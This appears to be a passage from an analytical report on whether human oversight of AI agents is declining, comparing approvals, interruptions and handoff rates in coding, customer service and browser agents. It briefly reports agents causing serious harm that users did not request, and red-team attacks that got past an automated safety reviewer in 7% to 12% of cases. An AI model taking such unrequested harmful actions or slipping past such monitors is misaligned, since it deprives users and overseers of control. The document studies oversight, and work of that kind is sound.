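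New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that people who approve each action in advance rarely need to interrupt, while people who have stopped approving watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, hypothesizes that those who watch the agent and interrupt it review approval requests less closely, but leaves this for others to test. If both are right, counting only approvals overstates the decline in supervision.

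Some users who stop approving actions aren't watching them either, though. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 25.2% of survey respondents said their attention was limited or had declined. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This figure probably counts different things from the interruption rate, so the fall need not conflict with that rate being higher among experienced users. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a typical Claude Code session has about four turns. If users interrupt 5% to 9% of turns, that is one interruption every three to five sessions, far fewer than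 3.3 per session. Unless the staff's sessions were much longer, their "interventions" must include other kinds of input, such as follow-up messages.

*SWE-chat* (2026) offers a check from outside the AI companies. It uses session logs that developers chose to publish with their code on GitHub, so these developers may not be typical. They interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and the rate was stable over time. Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns.

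Over the eight months of logs, the share of sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the finished code rose from under 20% to over 50%. Developers still objected to or corrected the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, and the rate was about the same in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code.

In the newest approval figures, from June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Anthropic reported that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Users who keep automated review, the default on most plans since August, also approve far fewer actions than before.

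The coding tool Cursor also has automated review. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that about 7% of chats in this mode have at least one interruption, meaning that the software stops to ask the user. In Anthropic's study, an interruption means that the user stops the software, so a low figure at Cursor doesn't contradict a higher one at Anthropic.

Gomes and McPeak compare the 7% with the roughly 40% of actions that were previously blocked for some business customers. But the 7% is a share of chats, not actions. If each action had an independent 40% chance of being blocked, more than 99% of ten-action chats would include at least one block. The improvement may therefore be larger than a drop from 40% to 7%, although these customers were probably not typical and a blocked action doesn't always interrupt the user.

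Approvals of individual actions are therefore falling in coding. The evidence doesn't show a similar fall in interruptions or corrections.

### Who is asked and what a mistake costs

Programmers choose whether a coding agent can act without their approval, so more auto-approval is some evidence that they trust it. In customer service, the business rather than the customer decides how hard it is to reach a representative, and it saves money when fewer people do. Fewer handoffs can therefore mean that the agent solves more problems or that the business has made representatives harder to reach.

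Programmers also choose less freely than they did when Anthropic collected its data. Many people never change a default, so the spread of automated review since August 2026 partly reflects Anthropic's choice of default.

| | Coding | Customer service | Browser and computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the amount of human involvement | The programmer, their employer and the developer of the agent | The business, within the law | The developer of the agent and the user |
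| Who answers when the agent needs help | The programmer who set the task | A representative who may be new to the case | The user, who may be away |
| Who suffers from a mistake first | Usually the programmer | The customer | The user, or someone who receives a message |
| Whether it can be undone | Often, if the code is not yet in use | A refund can, but lost time can't | A draft can, but a sent message usually can't |

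*From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends that agents provide checkpoints, so that developers can undo unwanted effects instead of catching every problem beforehand. Checkpoints make it reasonable to require approval for fewer file edits. They help much less when an agent wrongly tells a customer that their insurance covers a repair, because the customer may have paid for the repair by the time anyone notices.

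Some signals have rough equivalents. A customer who asks for a representative is like a programmer who interrupts a coding agent, because a person starts both events. An agent that decides to transfer a difficult case is more like Claude Code stopping to ask a question. Published handoff figures generally combine the two, so customer service has no figure directly comparable to the interruption rate in coding.

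### A sample of tool calls from several fields

Anthropic's February study also covers agents that other businesses build on its models. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 of their tool calls. About 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The share of calls with human involvement was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

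The sample comes from one period, late 2025 to early 2026, so it can't show a trend. It also provides little evidence about customer service, which made up at most a few percent of the calls. If the share was 3%, a fall in human involvement in customer service from 100% to zero would have lowered the overall rate by only three percentage points.

The figure for irreversible actions has the same weakness. It is 0.8%, or about 8,000 tool calls in a sample of this size, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. If customer service made up 3% of all tool calls and half of the irreversible ones, about 13% of customer-service actions would be irreversible. The average would still be low because so much of the traffic is programming.

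When classifying the calls, Claude also sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, for example when the agent was only analysing a message that a person had written. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds. But an employee may check an agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't see, which would make the true rate higher. Some of the actions were probably tests, too.

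In a 2025 report, Anthropic classified as automation 77% of business uses of its models through the same channel, compared with about half of uses on Claude.ai, its chat service. Automation means that the user delegates a task instead of working through it with Claude. This high automation rate is compatible with 73% of tool calls having someone in the loop, because a business can delegate a whole task and still have a person involved at some point.

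Because human involvement differs between simple and complex tasks, a change in the mix of tasks can change the overall rate over time even if the rate for each kind stays the same. For example, if complex tasks grew from 20% to 60% of the calls and the rest were simple, overall involvement would fall from 83% to 75%. To explain the gap, Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

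In customer service, harder tasks probably raise the handoff rate, because businesses send difficult cases to human representatives. If users brought harder tasks to both kinds of agent, the handoff rate could rise in customer service while the share of steps with human involvement fell in coding, even if both agents had improved equally.

### A lower handoff rate with more handoffs

The rise in Fin's resolution rate suggests that, at the businesses that use it, a smaller share of conversations now end with a human representative. The reversals at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank concerned staffing, not handoff rates. No one has published a handoff rate for the whole industry, or a rate for Fin that uses the same denominator throughout.

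A falling rate also doesn't mean that fewer customers reach a person. In this invented example, a business makes its AI agent available at all hours and on more pages of its website, and customers contact it three times as often:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per month | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Handoff rate | 40% | 20% |
| Handoffs per month | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Conversations without a handoff | 6,000 | 24,000 |

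If the handoff rate halves, representatives still receive more customers when the number of conversations more than doubles. If conversations triple, for example, representatives receive 50% more customers. This is a realistic concern, since demand for Intercom's own support more than quadrupled while Fin was taking over most of it.

The handoff rate better measures how often the agent finishes a conversation alone, but the total number of handoffs is more useful for deciding how many representatives to employ. A reader who saw only the rate might expect job cuts at a company that needed to hire.

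The same is true in coding. If 7% of a person's Cursor chats involve an interruption, someone who starts five chats a day has about one affected chat every three days, while someone who starts 100 has seven a day, even though the rate per chat is the same.

### How easier cases change the rate

Businesses often start by giving an AI agent some of their conversations and add more later. Suppose a business receives 1,000 simple questions and 500 hard ones each month. In the first month, representatives answer half of the simple questions, and the agent receives the other 1,000 questions. In a later month, the agent receives all 1,500. In both months, the agent hands off 10% of the simple questions it receives and 60% of the hard ones.

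| | First month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| Simple questions the agent receives | 500 | 1,000 |
| Hard questions the agent receives | 500 | 500 |
| Handoffs of simple questions | 50 | 100 |
| Handoffs of hard questions | 300 | 300 |
| Total handoffs | 350 | 400 |
| Handoff rate | 35% | 27% |
| All customers who reach a representative | 850 | 400 |

The handoff rate falls by about eight percentage points, although the agent needs help just as often with each kind of question. The number of handoffs rises slightly, but the number of customers who reach a representative falls by more than half, because the agent now receives 500 simple questions that representatives used to answer. The business relies less on people because it sends the agent more work.

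A company that sorted its conversations by type could separate the two effects:

*Change in rate = Σ (change in share × old rate) + Σ (new share × change in rate)*

Each sum covers every type of question. The first gives the effect of the change in the mix of questions, and the second gives the effect of handing off a larger or smaller share of each type. In the example, simple questions rise from 50% to 67% of the total and hard ones fall from 50% to 33%. The first sum is therefore 0.167 × 10% − 0.167 × 60%, or −8.3 percentage points, and the second is zero.

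Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) made a similar calculation to compare products. Claude rated the agent's autonomy from 1 to 5, and Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than Anthropic's other user products (its chat service and its office agent, Claude Cowork). About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more to Claude Code when producing the same kind of output, and the other third came from the different mix of outputs. Applying the method to customer service at two dates would show how much of a fall in the handoff rate was due to easier questions.

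Coding figures also need to be corrected for changes in the kind of work people do. Anthropic found that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the combined share spent on writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. If people interrupt more often when they are fixing code, this shift alone would have lowered the overall interruption rate. Anthropic didn't publish interruption rates for each kind of work, so there is no way to check this.

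### Confirmations and takeovers

Confirmation recall stayed roughly level in OpenAI's tests, but no developer of a browser or computer-use agent has published how many confirmation prompts users see on any date, and measuring a trend would require figures from at least two. Takeovers are also undocumented outside small studies such as *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, which measured one group of participants using a research agent.

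A fall in confirmations is nevertheless likely in some products. Automated review began in Anthropic's coding product, and on 22 October 2026 the company announced that it would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week. Saved logins should also reduce takeovers. But people may be giving their agents many more purchases and messages to handle, so the total number of prompts could still have risen.

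*How people are using Claude Cowork* (Anthropic, 2026) has no figures for approvals, interruptions or takeovers, although Anthropic had reported the first two for Claude Code five months earlier. For the article, Anthropic classified 1.2 million Cowork sessions from May 2026 by type of work. Business processes accounted for a third of them and customer support for 0.8%, or about 9,600 sessions, which is enough to calculate such rates.

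Cowork still asked for help when it needed permission or a decision. In July 2026 Anthropic let some subscribers answer these requests from a phone or the web (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This could greatly reduce how long a task waits for its user without reducing the number of requests. Human involvement would then appear to fall if a company measured it by waiting time, but not if it counted requests.

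| Measure | Direction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Coding** | | |
| Approvals of individual actions | Falling | New defaults and more rules that skip approval |
| Interruptions per turn | Stable over eight months, but higher among experienced users | *SWE-chat* and Anthropic |
| **Customer service** | | |
| Share of conversations Fin doesn't resolve | Falling by an uncertain amount | Fin's published averages |
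| Handoff rate with a constant denominator | Not measured publicly | None |
| Total handoffs | Not measured publicly | None |
| **Browser and computer use** | | |
| Confirmation recall | Stable | OpenAI's tests |
| Confirmation frequency | Not measured publicly | None |
| Takeovers | Not measured publicly | None |

### The case for a common decline

The best argument for a common decline is that the fields are becoming harder to separate. Companies reuse successful methods across products. Automated review, for example, became the default in most Claude apps about 11 weeks after it became the default in Claude Code. People also use coding agents for other work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that the company's legal, finance and recruiting departments had each made Codex their main AI tool by around April 2026.

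How much people delegate also seems to depend heavily on the product. Anthropic found that the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained a single human prompt. The gap in autonomy between the products was smaller when both used the same model but didn't disappear. If the product matters this much, office workers may start to delegate like programmers once they have similar tools.

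Better models would also tend to reduce the number of confirmation prompts. GPT-6 Astra's test results already give developers a reason to drop some prompts, though not those before payments.

This makes a decline in handoff and confirmation rates plausible for office work. It is weaker evidence for customer service, where the business delegates the work but the customer is the one who may want help. People who write articles in Claude Code may also be unusually comfortable delegating, and their colleagues may not follow their example.

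### The case that oversight has moved

Another possibility is that people are doing as much to control agents as before, but at a different time. They write the rules, choose which folders and websites an agent can reach, and monitor the result. A support manager who writes a refund procedure for Fin may influence thousands of conversations without taking part in any of them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* similarly recommends that programming teams agree in advance which actions may proceed, which need approval and who checks the effects.

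Anthropic has some evidence that automated review can work better than having users approve each action. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. But the sessions weren't a random sample, and users chose their own settings. If automated review also caused more harmless sessions to be flagged, the percentage with serious harm would be lower even if the review prevented no harm.

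A company can also improve a reviewer for all its users at once, which is much easier than retraining every user to read prompts more carefully. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking Anthropic's reviewer with invented dangerous actions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

This explanation fits coding well. Approvals have fallen, but programmers still interrupt and correct their agents. Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The study didn't track changes over time, so it doesn't show whether people have kept or gained control over planning.

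But a rule isn't always a form of oversight. Many of the rules Claude Code users had written were so broad that they allowed almost any command, and a user who writes such a rule has mostly stopped checking. Fewer prompts are equally consistent with oversight moving and with it disappearing. To show that oversight has moved, a company would have to count the hours people spend writing rules and reviewing finished work, and show that doing so prevents harm.

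### The case that law keeps the fields apart

Customer service may also differ because governments are starting to guarantee access to a person. A California law signed on 28 September 2026 will take effect on 1 January 2027. Faisal (2026), in *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent*, reports that it applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue that offer a customer-service chatbot to people in the state. These businesses may not present the chatbot as human, and when a customer asks for a person, they must try to provide one within 15 minutes or else arrange a callback within one business day.

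European rules also support access to human help in customer service. Wilson (2026), in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, reported in July that new EU rules would soon let shoppers ask for human help. Companies covered by Spain's law must meet its three-minute target for phone calls in at least 95% of cases, according to Clifford Chance's *Customer service under consumer protection law* (2026). These customer protection laws don't require programmers to approve a coding agent's edits.

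Responsibility for mistakes may widen the difference. A programmer who accepts bad code can often fix it before it affects anyone else, whereas a business has to answer to a customer whose refund its agent wrongly refused. Businesses therefore have a reason to keep people involved in sensitive cases even where no law requires it. But they also save money on every conversation an agent finishes, and the rise in Fin's resolution rate suggests that these savings have often mattered more so far.

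The legal explanation is the easiest of the three to test, because the rules have starting dates. A business could compare handoffs in California with those in other US states before and after January 2027, using the same agent and the same types of question. If handoffs rose only in California, the law would be the most likely cause. The business would have to count callbacks as handoffs, since a chat that ends with a phone appointment might otherwise be recorded as handled by the agent alone.

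Spain's law may produce better records, because companies bear the burden of proving that they comply (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025). To prove that they met the three-minute target, they will need to record when each caller asked for a person and when one answered.
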